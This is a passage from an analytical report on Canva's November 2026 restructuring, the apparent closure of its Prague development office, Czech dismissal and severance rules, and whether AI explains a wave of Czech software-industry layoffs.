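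The lower valuation mattered because many employees held shares and Canva was preparing to list on a stock exchange. In November 2025 Obrecht had suggested that a listing was probably "imminent in the next couple of years", but Shilovsky thought Canva might now have to wait longer while it looked for a way to make AI profitable. A company in that position has a reason to cut its other costs, and salaries are usually among the largest. Perkins gave different reasons for the restructuring, so its connection with the listing is only an inference.

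### What Perkins announced

Perkins sent her note to staff on Wednesday 4 November 2026, Sydney time, and Canva published it in its online newsroom. Some American reports give the date as 3 November because it was still Tuesday in the United States. She called the restructuring "without doubt the hardest moment in our thirteen-year history" and apologised for the pain it would cause.

The figure of 1,271 covers people who would lose their jobs, change roles or be asked to relocate. It implies a total staff of about 5,800. Perkins did not say how many of the 1,271 would have to leave, and Canva would not tell Information Age when it asked. Lin (2026) reported in *‘A master-class in how to handle layoffs’* on 6 November that the number was still undisclosed. Headlines about 1,271 layoffs were therefore wrong, or at least premature. Canva also did not publish a breakdown by country, department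 or job title, so its figures do not show how heavily the cuts fell on Prague or any other office.

Perkins wrote that 2026 had been Canva's hardest year yet and that growth had slowed for the first time in a decade. She had considered many alternatives and concluded that "small changes won’t be enough". She wrote that Canva needed to "refound" itself, by which she meant going back to small teams that could make their own decisions.

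Perkins's explanation was mostly about how Canva was organised. As the company grew, it had divided its work among more and more specialised teams, which led to "fragmented ownership". A feature might need work from several teams, with no single team responsible for the result. She wanted people to spend more time building and "less time navigating how work gets done".

Canva would therefore merge its Product, Growth and Platform divisions into one product organisation. In software companies, a growth team typically works on getting people to sign up and subscribe, while a platform team maintains technology that other teams share. Perkins said Canva had tried many ways of bringing the three divisions together in recent years. Canva would also remove layers of management, combine overlapping responsibilities and replace narrow specialist jobs with broader ones.

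The plan also changed where people would work. Canva had staff in 37 countries, which Perkins wrote had brought great benefits and talent but had "made it harder to bring the right people together to solve complex problems". Sydney would become the main base for more of the product teams and some other specialists, and Canva would ask some employees to move there. From January 2027, it would expect most hybrid workers to come into an office two or three days a week.

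This reversed Canva's earlier approach of buying small European companies and leaving their staff where they were. It also clearly disadvantaged any product team far from Sydney. A productive group could still lose its place because of its location or narrow speciality.

Canva sent those affected a calendar invitation to an optional individual meeting with a senior leader. Departing staff would keep access to their work email and Slack only until the end of that week, and Perkins planned a meeting for all staff on 10 November. *‘The hardest moment in our thirteen-year history’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the timing of the talks would vary with local rules. In some countries an employer has to consult employees or notify the authorities before dismissing a large group, so Canva could not have used a single worldwide timetable.

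### Canva's account of the role of AI

In the note, Perkins wrote that "new technology" was changing what people could make, how they made it and what they wanted from the products they used, but she did not mention generative AI directly. When Lin asked, a Canva spokesperson said AI was changing the products Canva built, and therefore the teams and skills the company needed, but was not replacing the people who were leaving.

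That denial rules out only one explanation, that Canva dismissed programmers because AI systems can now do their work. AI could still have caused the restructuring by raising Canva's costs, giving its users an alternative or making some of its skills less useful. The spokesperson more or less confirmed the last of these. There is good evidence for the first two from the summer, well before Canva had layoffs to explain.

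There is less evidence that AI directly replaced workers. The Straits Times' *Canva announces layoffs, job changes for about 22% of workforce* (2026), a Bloomberg report, placed Canva among software companies that were using AI to operate with fewer workers, but gave no example from Canva itself. The closest example is the technical writers of 2025, and Obrecht's message in the spring shows that at least one founder was comparing Canva with a much smaller company. Canva also had a strong reason to deny replacing workers with AI, since it sells AI tools to people who may worry about their own jobs. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing which jobs disappeared and whether people or AI now do that work.

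Canva's restructuring was also part of a wider trend of job cuts at Australian software companies. Atlassian had cut 1,600 jobs in March 2026, and WiseTech Global, which makes software for freight companies, announced 2,000 cuts the same year.

### The leaving package

Everyone leaving, in every country, would receive at least six months' salary. Canva would also continue their health cover for 12 months in countries where it already provided cover, and give them and their families access to its employee assistance programme for a year.

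Most of the other benefits were meant to help people find work. They included individual career coaching, practice interviews, a year of LinkedIn Premium and help with CVs from some of Canva's recruiters. Former employees could join a directory that Canva would share with investors, partners and other industry contacts. They could also keep their MacBooks.

Canva also removed the "cliff" on shares for people who had joined within the past year. Technology companies often grant shares that employees earn gradually, but under a cliff, an employee gets the first year's portion only after staying for twelve months. Canva did this so that new employees would not lose their shares because of when it dismissed them.

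The most unusual part was the Canva Collective Fund, which offered departing employees $10,000 grants to start a business or pursue a project. Employees could apply until 14 December, and Canva would take no ownership in return. Lin reported that early applications included plans for a book, a sustainable farm and a return to school. Canva did not say how many grants it would award, so the fund's value to the average departing employee is unclear.

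The package drew much praise, including from people who had never worked at Canva. It was generous by American standards. Lin compared it with the technology industry's 2024 average of 11.2 weeks' severance pay, reported by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Oracle, which laid off an estimated 20,000 to 30,000 people in March 2026, offered its American workers four weeks' pay for the first year of service and one more for each further year, up to 26 weeks. Canva's minimum was about equal to that maximum. Greenwood quoted a sceptic on social media who thought that none of it gave people real security.

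Canva's severance compares less favourably in countries where the law already requires severance pay, because its six-month minimum included statutory entitlements. If the law guaranteed someone two months' pay, for example, Canva would have to add only four. The press reports do not make clear whether wages paid during a notice period also counted towards the six months, which could make a difference of several months' pay for an employee with a long notice period.

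## The end of development in Prague

A week after Perkins's note to staff, Lupa.cz reported that the restructuring had reached the Czech Republic. A copy saved on Wednesday 11 November 2026 shows "Dnes" ("today") in place of a date, so Lupa probably published the article that day.

### What Lupa reported

Sedlák wrote that Canva's Czech development centre "v podstatě končí" ("is essentially ending"). Until then Canva had employed about 50 people in Prague. The overwhelming majority had received notice and had "pár dní na odchod" ("a few days to leave"). The rest of the article covers the global restructuring, the 2021 purchase and the state of the software business, with no other news about Prague.

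Sedlák attributed the news to "Lupa's information" and named no source. He is an experienced technology journalist on the site's staff, and Lupa had covered the sale of Smartmockups in 2021. His figures for the whole company match Canva's, and his figure for Prague matches its recruitment profile on StartupJobs. The report is therefore credible, but it is a single account from an unknown source. If the source was an employee who had just lost a job, for example, they could have described events in the office accurately but been vague about the legal details.

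Sedlák gave no exact number of dismissals. The overwhelming majority of about 50 people would be at least 40, so up to ten may have stayed, moved or not yet heard. He wrote that some Canva employees could relocate, but he was describing the company as a whole, and it is unknown whether anyone in Prague received such an offer. The phrase "in essence" is also consistent with a few people remaining. Canva had advertised Prague jobs outside product development, including an analyst and an office manager, and some people in those jobs may have kept them.

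The article does not list the teams or products that Canva cut. If all development was ending, the cuts presumably covered the mockups and 3D group as well as the photo editing engineers. In that case, the mockup tool would need new maintainers, because the Prague team had been responsible for it across Canva. Perkins wanted more product teams in Sydney, so a team there is most likely to take over, but Canva has not named one. There is also no report that Canva planned to withdraw the tool.

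Canva's spokesperson told Lin that the restructuring would prepare the company to build new kinds of products, but did not mention Prague. Sedlák's article has no comment from Canva on the closure and quotes neither Nekvinda nor Zajíc. It is unclear whether Nekvinda, who had led the Czech team since the purchase, lost his job.

### Prague and Canva's other European offices

The cuts hit Prague much harder than Canva as a whole. At the company-wide rate of 22%, the restructuring would have affected 11 people in an office of 50, and some of those 11 might only have changed roles or moved. If Sedlák is right, at least 40 received notice.

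Prague was too small for its closure to reveal much about the other offices. Even if all 50 people there were among the 1,271, they would make up only 4% of the total, and without them the share for the rest of Canva would still be about 21%. These figures are consistent with Canva closing several other small offices or none.

Canva had gained European teams through acquisitions, and in 2023 it also opened a campus in London. McGlauflin and Abrams (2023) reported that by October of that year it had eight campuses and seven smaller coworking hubs worldwide, and did not require most employees to come in. Under that policy, it mattered little that a team of a few dozen people worked on the other side of the world from headquarters. The distance became more important in 2026, when Perkins wanted people who worked on the same problem to be in the same place.

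Vienna is the closest comparison, because Canva bought Kaleido, which was based there, together with Smartmockups. Kaleido had an advantage by 2026 because it specialised in AI for images, which Canva was still investing in. But it was also a specialist group far from Sydney, and the new structure put such teams at risk.

There appears to be no public information on how the restructuring affected Canva's offices in Vienna, Berlin or London. That is only weak evidence that they survived, since the news from Prague came out through one short article in the local press. Information Age wrote that Canva would ask some people to relocate to "centralised hubs", in the plural, so a European office may have gained staff.

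### When dismissals count as collective

The main Czech rules on dismissal are in the Labour Code (*zákon č. 262/2006 Sb., zákoník práce*). An employer can dismiss someone only for a reason listed in the code. Three of these reasons are organisational: the employer or part of it closes, it moves, or a reorganisation makes the employee redundant. Closing a development centre could count as closing part of the employer or as redundancy. The notice period and severance are the same in either case.

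The choice matters more to people on maternity or parental leave. The code protects them from dismissal for redundancy, but not when the employer, or the part of it where they work, closes. In July, Canva was looking for someone to cover a colleague's maternity leave in Prague, so it had at least one such employee there.

Czech law places extra duties on an employer that dismisses many people at once, which it calls a collective dismissal (hromadné propouštění). The threshold depends on the size of the company that employs the staff. For a company with 20 to 100 employees, it is ten dismissals for organisational reasons within 30 days, according to Eurofound's *Czechia* (2015), a summary by the EU agency that studies working conditions. If the employer was Canva's Czech company, with about 50 people, ten dismissals were enough, and Sedlák's account suggests there were at least 40.

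An employer and an employee can end a job by mutual agreement, but such agreements count towards the threshold of ten only if the employer has dismissed at least five other people by notice in the same period. If Canva had persuaded every Prague employee to sign an agreement, there would legally have been no collective dismissal, even with 50 people leaving. Sedlák's statement that most of them received notice makes this less likely, though journalists often use the word "notice" loosely.

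An employer planning a collective dismissal must inform its trade union and works council in writing at least 30 days before it gives anyone notice, including its reasons, how many people it plans to dismiss, what jobs they do and how it will choose them. It must then discuss with the staff's representatives how to avoid the dismissals or soften their effects. MPSV, the Czech labour ministry, lists a suitable job at another of the employer's workplaces as one possible measure. Canva's relocation offers could serve the same purpose, although a job in Sydney would probably be with a different company in the group.

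None of the reports mentions a union or works council at Canva CZ. Where neither exists, the employer must inform each affected employee, according to *Hromadné propouštění zaměstnanců* on the Czech legal news site epravo.cz. It must also send the same information to the regional branch of the Labour Office, the state employment service, at least 30 days before giving notice.

After the talks, the employer sends the Labour Office a second report with its final decision and the results of the talks. The report must arrive at least 30 days before the employees' jobs end. If it arrives late, the jobs last longer, unless an employee waives the extension. An older guide by MPSV (2018) lists an employer's failure to meet its collective dismissal duties among the reasons a notice period can lengthen.

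If Canva first told the Czech staff and the Labour Office of its plans on 4 November, the day of the global announcement, it could give notice from 4 December under these deadlines. With a two-month notice period, the jobs would end on 4 February 2027 at the earliest, and the second report would have to reach the Labour Office by 5 January.

Sedlák, however, wrote around 11 November that most people had already received notice. If those were formal notices in a collective dismissal, Canva had to inform the staff by 12 October, more than three weeks before Perkins's announcement. It may have done so confidentially. Alternatively, Canva may have told people in November that their jobs would end and planned to deliver the formal notices later, and Lupa's source may have called this notice. Stan reported that the timing of Canva's talks with staff would depend on local rules, which fits a later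 Czech timetable but does not confirm one.

The Labour Office could help settle the question. In February 2026, somebody asked its Prague branch under the freedom of information law how many collective dismissals employers based in Prague 8 had reported in the previous three months. The branch answered that it had records of two planned dismissals, according to Úřad práce ČR's *Žádost o poskytnutí informací* (2026). The requester did not ask for the employers' names, and it is uncertain whether the office would release them. But even a count by district and month could show whether an employer had reported a collective dismissal at about the right time.

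### Notice and severance

An employee dismissed for organisational reasons has a notice period of at least two months, during which they stay in the job on normal pay. According to epravo.cz, shorter periods are exceptions for other situations, such as a one-month minimum after poor performance or a breach of duty.

The flexinovela, an amendment meant to make the labour market more flexible, changed the start of the notice period from 1 June 2025. Previously, according to epravo.cz, the period began on the first day of the month after the employee received the notice. Now it begins on the day the employee receives the notice and ends on the same date two months later, or on the last day of that month if it has no such date.

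The change can cost an employee several weeks' pay. Under the current rule, notice delivered on 11 November 2026 expires on 11 January 2027. Under the old rule, the notice period would have run from 1 December to 31 January, ending 20 days later. *Aktuální úprava výpovědní doby dle zákoníku práce*, published on epravo.cz in May 2026, still treats the new rule as current.

Severance comes on top of pay during the notice period and depends on length of service. Someone with less than a year at the company is entitled to at least one month's average earnings, someone with one to two years to at least two months', and anyone with two years or more to at least three months'. An employee who started in 2018 would therefore have the same legal minimum as an engineer Canva hired in 2024. Average earnings can include bonuses, so a month's severance may be more than a month's basic salary.

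This scale dates from 2012, and the flexinovela did not change it. The amendment did change payments to people who lose their jobs because of a work injury or an occupational disease. They used to receive severance of twelve months' earnings from the employer, but now an insurer pays them one-off compensation instead, according to *10 nejdůležitějších změn v pracovním právu pro rok 2026* (2026), a guide by the Czech law firm 3ADVOKÁTI and the legal publisher ATLAS GROUP. The example below assumes that the scale for redundancy had not changed by November 2026.

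### What Canva's package added

Canva has not said publicly whether its minimum of six months' salary includes pay during the notice period. If it does, the minimum added less to what Czech law already guaranteed.

For example, an employee with three years' service earns 100,000 crowns a month before tax, with no bonuses. By law she receives 200,000 crowns for the two months of notice and 300,000 crowns in severance. The total is 500,000 crowns, or five months' salary.

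If notice pay counts towards Canva's minimum of six months' salary, the company has to add 100,000 crowns to bring her total to 600,000. If it does not count, she receives 200,000 crowns for the notice period plus six months' salary, for a total of 800,000. Canva then adds 300,000 crowns, because the severance she was already due covers half of the six months' salary.

People with shorter service gained more from the promise because the law guaranteed them less:

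| Length of service | Notice pay plus severance required by law | Canva's addition if notice pay counts | Canva's addition if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 3 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 1 to less than 2 years | 4 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 2 years or more | 5 months | 1 month | 3 months |

The table assumes that Canva paid exactly its minimum and that nobody's contract had a longer notice period. Either assumption could be wrong. Canva promised "at least" six months and may have offered more to its longest-serving employees.

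Canva's wording fits either interpretation. It wrote the promise for employees in many countries, and in Australia, its home country, the national minimum employment standards include both notice and redundancy pay, so Canva might well count both. But a Czech employee who works through her notice is earning ordinary wages, and it would seem odd to call them part of a leaving package. The difference is two months' salary per person, which would be 8 million crowns for 40 people earning 100,000 crowns a month.

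Before Canva added anything, long-serving employees in Prague were due three months' severance. That is about 13 weeks, close to the 11.2-week average that Lin quoted for the technology industry. The package was therefore a smaller improvement for them than for most American employees, who have no general legal right to severance pay.

### How people could leave within days

Canva may have observed the two-month notice period even if employees had only a few days to leave. The law allows several ways for someone to stop working almost at once, and no source says which applied in Prague.

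The simplest option is for the employer to release people from work during their notice period. They stop coming to the office but remain employees until the period ends. Under Czech law, an employer that gives its staff no work generally has to pay them their full average earnings. An engineer could therefore leave the Prague office in November and still be on Canva's payroll in January.

This would also fit Canva's plan to cut off departing staff's email and Slack at the end of the week of the announcement, since few people at a software company can do much work without them. The dates do not match exactly, because that week had already ended when Lupa wrote on 11 November that people in Prague still had a few days. Either the Prague office was on a later timetable or Lupa's source had described the situation some days earlier.

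Alternatively, Canva and its employees may have ended their contracts by agreement. The two sides can choose any end date, even the same day, without a notice period. The agreement must be in writing, according to *Základní pracovněprávní vztahy 2*, a guide from the trade-union website odbory.info. An employee who signs one because of a reorganisation is still entitled to severance, but gives up the two months' notice pay unless the agreement makes up for it.

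Canva's package could have made up for the notice pay an employee lost by signing an agreement. If notice pay counts towards Canva's minimum, the employee with three years' service would receive 600,000 crowns whether she served out her notice or signed an agreement in November. Signing would also let her start another job immediately without asking Canva's permission. If notice pay does not count, she would receive 800,000 crowns by serving out her notice and only 600,000 by signing, unless the agreement offered more than the minimum.

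Some of the 50 people may also have been contractors. Many Czech programmers are self-employed and invoice their main or only client. The Labour Code's rules on notice and severance do not normally cover them, so how quickly the client can end the work depends on their contracts. Contractors also do not count towards the threshold for a collective dismissal. Sedlák wrote that Canva "employed" about 50 people, which suggests ordinary employment, but in a short news report that word could easily cover everyone who worked in the office.

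Staff could have left in different ways. A contractor might have finished within days, while one employee signed an agreement and another stayed on the payroll into the new year. Sedlák's account fits any of these arrangements and contains no evidence that Canva broke Czech law.

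## How Czech media explained the cuts, and how far AI accounts for them

In his headline, Sedlák called Canva another victim of "the AI market". His brief explanation was that AI was putting companies under pressure, Perkins thought Canva had to become agile again, and the company was investing in AI tools and needed capital. These are reasons for a worldwide restructuring, but they don't explain why Canva dismissed nearly everyone in Prague while keeping most of its staff elsewhere.

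### What Czech journalists wrote

Sedlák wrote that Canva defended the changes partly by citing pressure from AI. Perkins had been vaguer in her note to staff, mentioning only "new technology". Sedlák also wrote that Canva needed capital, but gave no source for this.

Six days before Lupa's report, CDR.cz's *Canvu používají stovky milionů lidí. Přesto teď firma zažívá své nejtěžší období* covered the restructuring without mentioning Prague. Its author, Lukáš Čihák, listed the American site TechCrunch as his source. He called it a strange paradox of the technology market that a company with rising revenue and, by its own count, nine years of profit was dismissing people. He pointed to slower growth, competition from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the cost of AI. He wrote that Perkins had admitted to investors in August that Canva's AI features were too expensive to run and that the company relied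 too much on outside models.

Compound growth explains much of the paradox. A company with revenue of $3 billion that grows by 30% a year will have about $11.1 billion after five years. At 20% a year it will have about $7.5 billion, a third less. Investors pay for that later revenue and managers hire for it, so a company that lowers its forecast may have too many staff while its sales are still rising.

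The business daily Hospodářské noviny covered how programmers were faring that autumn. Two days before Lupa's report, Vlková (2026), in *Chcete lepší důkaz paniky mezi ajťáky kvůli AI?*, wrote that AI had replaced some IT workers, while others were getting used to managing AI agents instead of doing the work themselves. A month later, Matějková (2026), in *Propouštění ve velkých technologických korporacích dopadá i na české „ajťáky“*, wrote that companies were relying more on cheaper AI and investing less in people. According to a caption in her article, the companies hope to do more work with fewer employees but don't yet know whether they will manage it.

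These journalists were describing different things. "AI caused the layoffs" can mean that AI tools now do the developers' work, that customers have moved to AI products, that the cost of AI has strained the budget, or that competition over AI has led a company to reorganise and close distant offices. Sedlák's phrase "the AI market" suggests lost customers and high costs more than automated programming, but a reader who sees only the headline could easily assume that AI tools had replaced the developers.

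### The layoffs around Canva

Sedlák wrote that layoffs at software companies were "rolling" through the Czech market. In autumn 2026, Lupa used the word *další* ("another") in its headlines about SUSE, Pipedrive and Canva.

An earlier case was Productboard, a Czech company whose software helps other firms decide which features to build. Its founder, Hubert Palán, announced in April that it was becoming an "AI-only" organisation and dismissed almost a third of the staff, according to Lupa.cz's *ProductBoard*. He said he preferred a single cut to a drawn-out process.

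Mews makes software for hotels. Its founder, Richard Valtr, wrote that AI was "fundamentally changing the economics of hospitality", according to the travel-industry site PhocusWire. Brejlová's *Jednorožec Mews propouští* also reported his argument that the company had to change because AI was changing the world around it. The cuts at Mews affected all teams and countries but largely spared people who dealt with customers. Mews was growing quickly, and a spokesperson told the trade publication Hotel Dive that the cuts were a "proactive decision".

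The German company SUSE, which develops versions of the Linux operating system, attributed its job cuts to AI and automation. Sedlák, in *V Česku propouští další velká softwarová společnost*, suspected that another reason was to make the company more attractive to buyers by lowering staff costs. EQT, the private-equity fund that owns SUSE, had been looking for a buyer for some time. SUSE had first offered employees voluntary departures, but few accepted.

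The closest parallel to Canva is Pipedrive, an Estonian company that makes sales-tracking software for small businesses. In late October its chief executive, Paulo Cunha, told staff that it would have fewer teams, management layers and offices, according to Daily Baltic's *Pipedrive plans sweeping cuts and fewer offices* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Pipedrive to lay off 236 employees in Estonia* (2026) reported that by 24 November the company planned to close its Lisbon and Prague offices and cut 62% of its jobs in Estonia.

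The series continued after Canva. JetBrains, which has Russian founders and headquarters in Prague, makes tools for programmers. Sedlák reported in *Ruský softwarový fenomén s centrálou v Praze propouští kvůli AI* that the company was offering half a year's pay to people who left voluntarily, and up to a year's pay to those with long service. He warned that such offers typically come before compulsory dismissals. e15's *Německý technologický gigant chystá kvůli AI zrušit nejméně deset tisíc pracovních míst* reported that the German business-software company SAP was planning a much larger reorganisation for the AI era.

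### Unions at software companies

Some staff at Mews responded by announcing a union at the end of October. Sedlák reports in *Zaměstnanci českého jednorožce založili odbory* that they wanted a binding collective agreement, information about layoffs and reorganisations, and a chance to comment before managers made decisions. Valtr replied that people at Mews had always been free to speak up, and that he looked forward to their suggestions.

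The Mews group belongs to the ICT Union, which IT and call-centre workers have been able to join since summer 2021, according to the union's *What do we do?*. Counting Mews, the union had branches in nine companies, including Microsoft, Red Hat, Infosys and Expedia, and Vlková expected more to follow.

Pipedrive's Czech staff founded a union especially quickly. Lupa's headline said they had done it "in record time", and Sedlák's Canva article already linked to that report on 11 November, so it took them no more than about two weeks from the first news of the cuts. Despite this, Pipedrive was still planning to close the office on 24 November.

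A Czech employer must discuss each dismissal with the union in advance, even when there are too few for a collective dismissal, but the union generally can't veto them. SUSE's union, which employees had founded that spring, complained that the company had not met all the requirements of the Labour Code, particularly on consultation. SUSE had 181 employees in the Czech Republic, and a collective dismissal at a company of that size means at least 10% of staff. Of the 14 people leaving, one had resigned earlier. The 13 involuntary departures were about 7% of staff, so the complaint may concern the duty to discuss individual dismissals.

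It is not known whether anyone at Canva CZ tried to found a union. Employees had little time to do so between the announcement on 4 November and the reported notices a week later.

### How large the Czech wave was

The reports give company-wide totals more often than Czech ones.

| Company | Cuts worldwide | Cuts in the Czech Republic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productboard | More than 30% of staff | Unknown | Lupa.cz |
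| Mews | About 15% of 1,350 staff | Unknown | Sedlák |
| SUSE | Up to 240 | 14 so far, one of them voluntary | Sedlák |
| Pipedrive | About 500, plus some in Berlin | About 40 | Daily Baltic |
| Canva | An unknown part of 1,271 | Probably at least 40 | Sedlák |
| JetBrains | Unknown | Unknown | Sedlák |
| SAP | At least 10,000 | Unknown | e15 |

The Pipedrive total is correct only if everyone in Lisbon and Prague leaves. The Mews figure is also uncertain, because 15% of 1,350 is just over 200 people, while PhocusWire put the cut at about 170.

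The Czech job losses for which there are figures add up to about 94. The real total must be higher, since Mews has its headquarters in the Czech Republic and Productboard is a Czech company. SAP employs about 4,000 people in the country and, according to Matějková, is cutting about 9% of its workforce. If those cuts were spread evenly across countries, about 360 Czech jobs would go.

Other companies were hiring. Sedlák reports in *Firmy v Česku propouští kvůli AI* that FTMO, a Prague company that rewards people for successful simulated trading, planned to open 300 Czech jobs over fourteen months, 200 of them technical. That is more than three times the 94 known job losses, although FTMO had announced the jobs but not filled them. A list of layoffs can't show whether Czech IT employment fell overall, because it leaves out both this kind of hiring and companies that shrink by not replacing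 people who resign.

Sedlák wrote most of the Lupa articles in this series, and they refer to one another. In the JetBrains article, he wrote that layoffs caused by AI were sweeping through Czech IT, and linked to his article on Canva. The Canva article contains a few sentences on AI pressure and no evidence that AI replaced anyone in Prague. The series shows that many companies were cutting jobs at the same time, but each case needs its own evidence about the cause.

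*Ze 13 zájemců na jednu pozici je nyní 32* (Mareš, 2026) reports that a technology job that used to attract 13 applicants was attracting 32 by July 2026. This fits a weaker job market, but there are other possible explanations. Suppose 100 vacancies attract 1,300 applications. The average rises to 32 per vacancy if companies cut the vacancies to about 41 and the number of applications stays the same. It also rises to 32 without any job losses if the number of vacancies stays the same and each applicant sends about two and a half times as many applications, which is easy when a chatbot writes the cover letters.

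The Úřad práce ČR recorded two planned collective dismissals in Prague 8, but its count ended in February 2026, before Productboard's cuts, so it can't show what happened in the autumn. It also covered employers of every kind in only one district. Even a current national count would miss some of these cuts. The 13 involuntary departures at SUSE are probably too few to be included, and such a count can also leave out people who leave voluntarily.

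### AI as an excuse

Employers have a reason to exaggerate the role of AI in layoffs, because saying they are replacing people with AI may impress investors, while admitting they hired too many people makes them look badly managed. Lupa itself published this objection in *Propouštění kvůli AI je mnohdy clona* ("Layoffs because of AI are often a screen"), where Koutský argued that the AI explanation often hides reckless spending, ordinary cost-cutting and incompetent management, and that many people uncritically accept it as technological progress.

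SUSE fits his argument well, because its owner's search for a buyer is a plausible reason to cut costs with or without AI. Sergei Anikin, Pipedrive's former chief technology officer, similarly thought that company's American majority owner probably wanted to sell its stake, according to Деловые ведомости's *Бывший топ-менеджер Pipedrive* (2026), though he was judging from the outside. Neither case rules out an effect of AI, because an owner who wants to cut costs before a sale can cut deeper if AI tools let the remaining staff do more.

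Canva also had ordinary financial motives, including a possible stock-market listing. But it didn't use AI as an excuse in the way Koutský described. Perkins mostly blamed the company's structure, and a spokesperson denied that AI was replacing the people who were leaving. The claim that Prague was a victim of AI came mainly from Sedlák, who had looked for another motive at SUSE but not at Canva.

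### AI tools and the developers' work

In 2026, programmers could hand much of their routine work to AI agents, and some Czech employers said openly that this was changing how many people they needed. In a Hospodářské noviny headline that Vlková links to, Valtr says three jobs at Mews have become one, because a person with AI should be able to handle a task from start to finish.

The best case for applying this to Canva CZ is that AI makes a team's knowledge of its code easier to replace. The Prague team had worked on mockups since 2021 and knew why its software worked as it did. Normally such knowledge makes an office hard to close, because another team needs months to learn an unfamiliar system. An AI agent can read the code, explain it and fix many of the faults. Canva could therefore hand the mockup tool to a few engineers in Sydney with less risk than a few years earlier. In that case,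 AI would have made the closure easier without replacing the Prague staff one for one.

No source reports that Canva did this. The size of the cut also suggests that higher productivity was not the only reason for it. If a company dismisses 30% of its staff and wants the same output, each remaining employee has to produce about 43% more. That was ambitious but conceivable for Productboard. If Canva dismissed 40 of 50 people in Prague and expected the other ten to do all the work, each would have to produce five times as much. Canva much more likely moved the work to other teams or stopped some of it.

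The number of developers a company needs also depends on how much software it wants. FTMO's technology chief, Marek Vašíček, told Lupa that his company had "more ideas than people" to build them, and that the more it managed to do with AI, the more good people it needed. If a company's developers become 43% more productive, it needs 30% fewer of them to produce the same amount of software, but 40% more to produce twice as much. Canva had just lowered its growth forecast, so it had less reason than FTMO to use higher productivity to expand.

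According to Деловые ведомости's *Рекрутер о переменах на рынке труда* (2026), recruiters in Estonia said AI was taking over more of the tasks companies used to give beginners, but was far from explaining all the layoffs, including Pipedrive's. This kind of replacement fits Prague poorly, because most of Canva's known job advertisements there were for senior engineers, managers and specialists.

Canva's future job advertisements could help settle how far AI accounts for the cuts. If Canva soon hires graphics engineers in Sydney to work on mockups and 3D, it has moved the work. If two or three people there maintain the product without new hires, AI tools probably replaced at least part of the team.

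### Customers who turn to AI products

JetBrains' best-known product, IntelliJ IDEA, is an integrated development environment, a program in which developers write, test and correct code. Developers need such a program less when they ask an AI agent to write the code. Brejlová wrote in *Produkt zahodit, firmu zeštíhlit a přeskládat. Nové technologie nutí firmy začít znovu* that this problem was wider, and that many technology companies had long succeeded with products that stopped making sense as AI developed.

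AI can also leave a company with fewer customers without replacing its product, because people who would have been happy with the product may never hear of it. Pipedrive used to get many customers through website visits it didn't pay for. Cunha said these visits had fallen because more small businesses were now asking AI for recommendations, while visits through advertising were becoming more expensive.

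The evidence that AI explains Canva's cuts is mixed. One person told The Information that users were turning to ChatGPT. AI was slowing Canva's growth, but its revenue was still rising by about a quarter, and CDR.cz noted that hundreds of millions of people used its editor.

Generative image models threatened the mockup library more than most other parts of Canva. If that was why Canva closed software development in Prague, people should have made fewer mockups in Canva after image models improved, or mockup use should at least have grown more slowly than use of the rest of the product. Canva has published no figures that would show this.

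The Prague staff were also working on 3D models and, judging by Canva's advertisements, on AI photo effects. Competition from image models gives Canva a good reason to stop photographing mugs and T-shirts, but also more reason to improve its AI photo editing. If Sedlák is right that development in Prague essentially ended, Canva stopped work there that was growing as well as work that image models threatened.

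### The cost of AI

JetBrains made its first loss in 2025, even though its revenue rose to 16 billion crowns. Sedlák blamed the loss on the changes AI had brought. Since revenue was rising, the loss must have come more from higher costs than from departing customers. JetBrains was developing its own programming models, adding outside ones to its products and buying servers with expensive Nvidia chips. It also announced higher subscription prices from February 2027.

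Canva had the same two expenses, outside models and its own research, and its AI costs had already forced it to slow the rollout of new features. Those costs probably contributed to the restructuring as a whole.

They explain the choice of Prague much less well, because the savings there were probably small relative to Canva's revenue. If the 50 people there earned an average of 140,000 crowns a month, the middle of the range in Canva's old advertisement for a technical lead, and employer social and health insurance added about a third, the total would be about 112 million crowns a year, or $5.4 million at roughly 21 crowns to the dollar. Rent, equipment and shares would add to this, but salaries and insurance would be less than 0.2% of Canva's probable revenue of about $3 billion.

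At the same average cost, all 1,271 jobs in the restructuring would cost about $137 million a year, or between 4% and 5% of revenue. Saving that much would help a company with large computing bills, but the figure is an upper estimate for this level of pay, because not all of the 1,271 people were leaving. Canva would also save little or nothing in the first half-year, because it promised everyone who left at least six months' salary.

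Experienced engineers usually cost less in Prague than in Sydney, so reducing salaries was probably not Canva's main aim. Moving the work to Australia could save money only if fewer people did it, or if Canva benefited in some other way from having them closer together.

### Reorganisation and distance

Perkins wanted smaller teams that could decide for themselves, with more product staff in Sydney. Cunha had given almost the same reasons at Pipedrive a week earlier. He wanted most of the core teams to work from the same offices, with fewer meetings and managers, and said that earlier steps had been right but not enough. Within a month, both software companies had begun winding down work at Prague offices of 40 to 50 people, and both said that concentrating staff was one of their reasons.

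Pipedrive was also closing its Lisbon office, which had 220 employees, more than a quarter of the company, so size alone didn't decide which offices it kept. Lisbon and Prague were both outside Estonia, where Pipedrive began and had its largest staff. Even in Estonia, 236 of 380 people were losing their jobs.

The link with AI is indirect but plausible. When products and customers' habits change every few months, a company loses more by waiting for several teams in distant time zones to agree. Cunha made this connection when he described how quickly AI was changing what small businesses bought and expected. At Canva, Obrecht had warned staff in the spring about Anthropic's speed. The German translation company DeepL also moved to smaller, autonomous teams and less hierarchy when it cut about 250 jobs, a quarter of its staff, in May 2026, according to Eurofound's *DeepL* (2026).

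However, companies were merging departments and closing branches long before generative AI, and Perkins wrote that Canva had been trying for years to bring its product divisions together. Executives can always say that the market requires speed, and outsiders can hardly check this. Still, the timing supports a connection to AI in Canva's case. Canva could tolerate some friction between its offices while it was growing by 30% a year, but AI costs and competition had slowed its growth only a few months before the cuts.

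The Prague evidence fits a reorganisation better than the other explanations. The cuts fell far more heavily on Prague than on Canva as a whole, and they apparently ended nearly all development there, including work on old templates, new 3D tools and AI photo effects. If Canva had been removing outdated skills or using AI to make each team smaller, it would more likely have kept some of those groups in Prague. AI helps explain why Canva restructured in 2026, but Prague's distance from Sydney better explains the scale of the cuts there.

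Comparing Prague with Vienna could help test this explanation, because Canva's Vienna team is about as far from Sydney but specialises in AI for images. If Canva also ended development in Vienna, distance probably mattered most. If it kept that team, distance alone can't explain the Prague closure, and Canva may have thought mockups less worth keeping than image AI.
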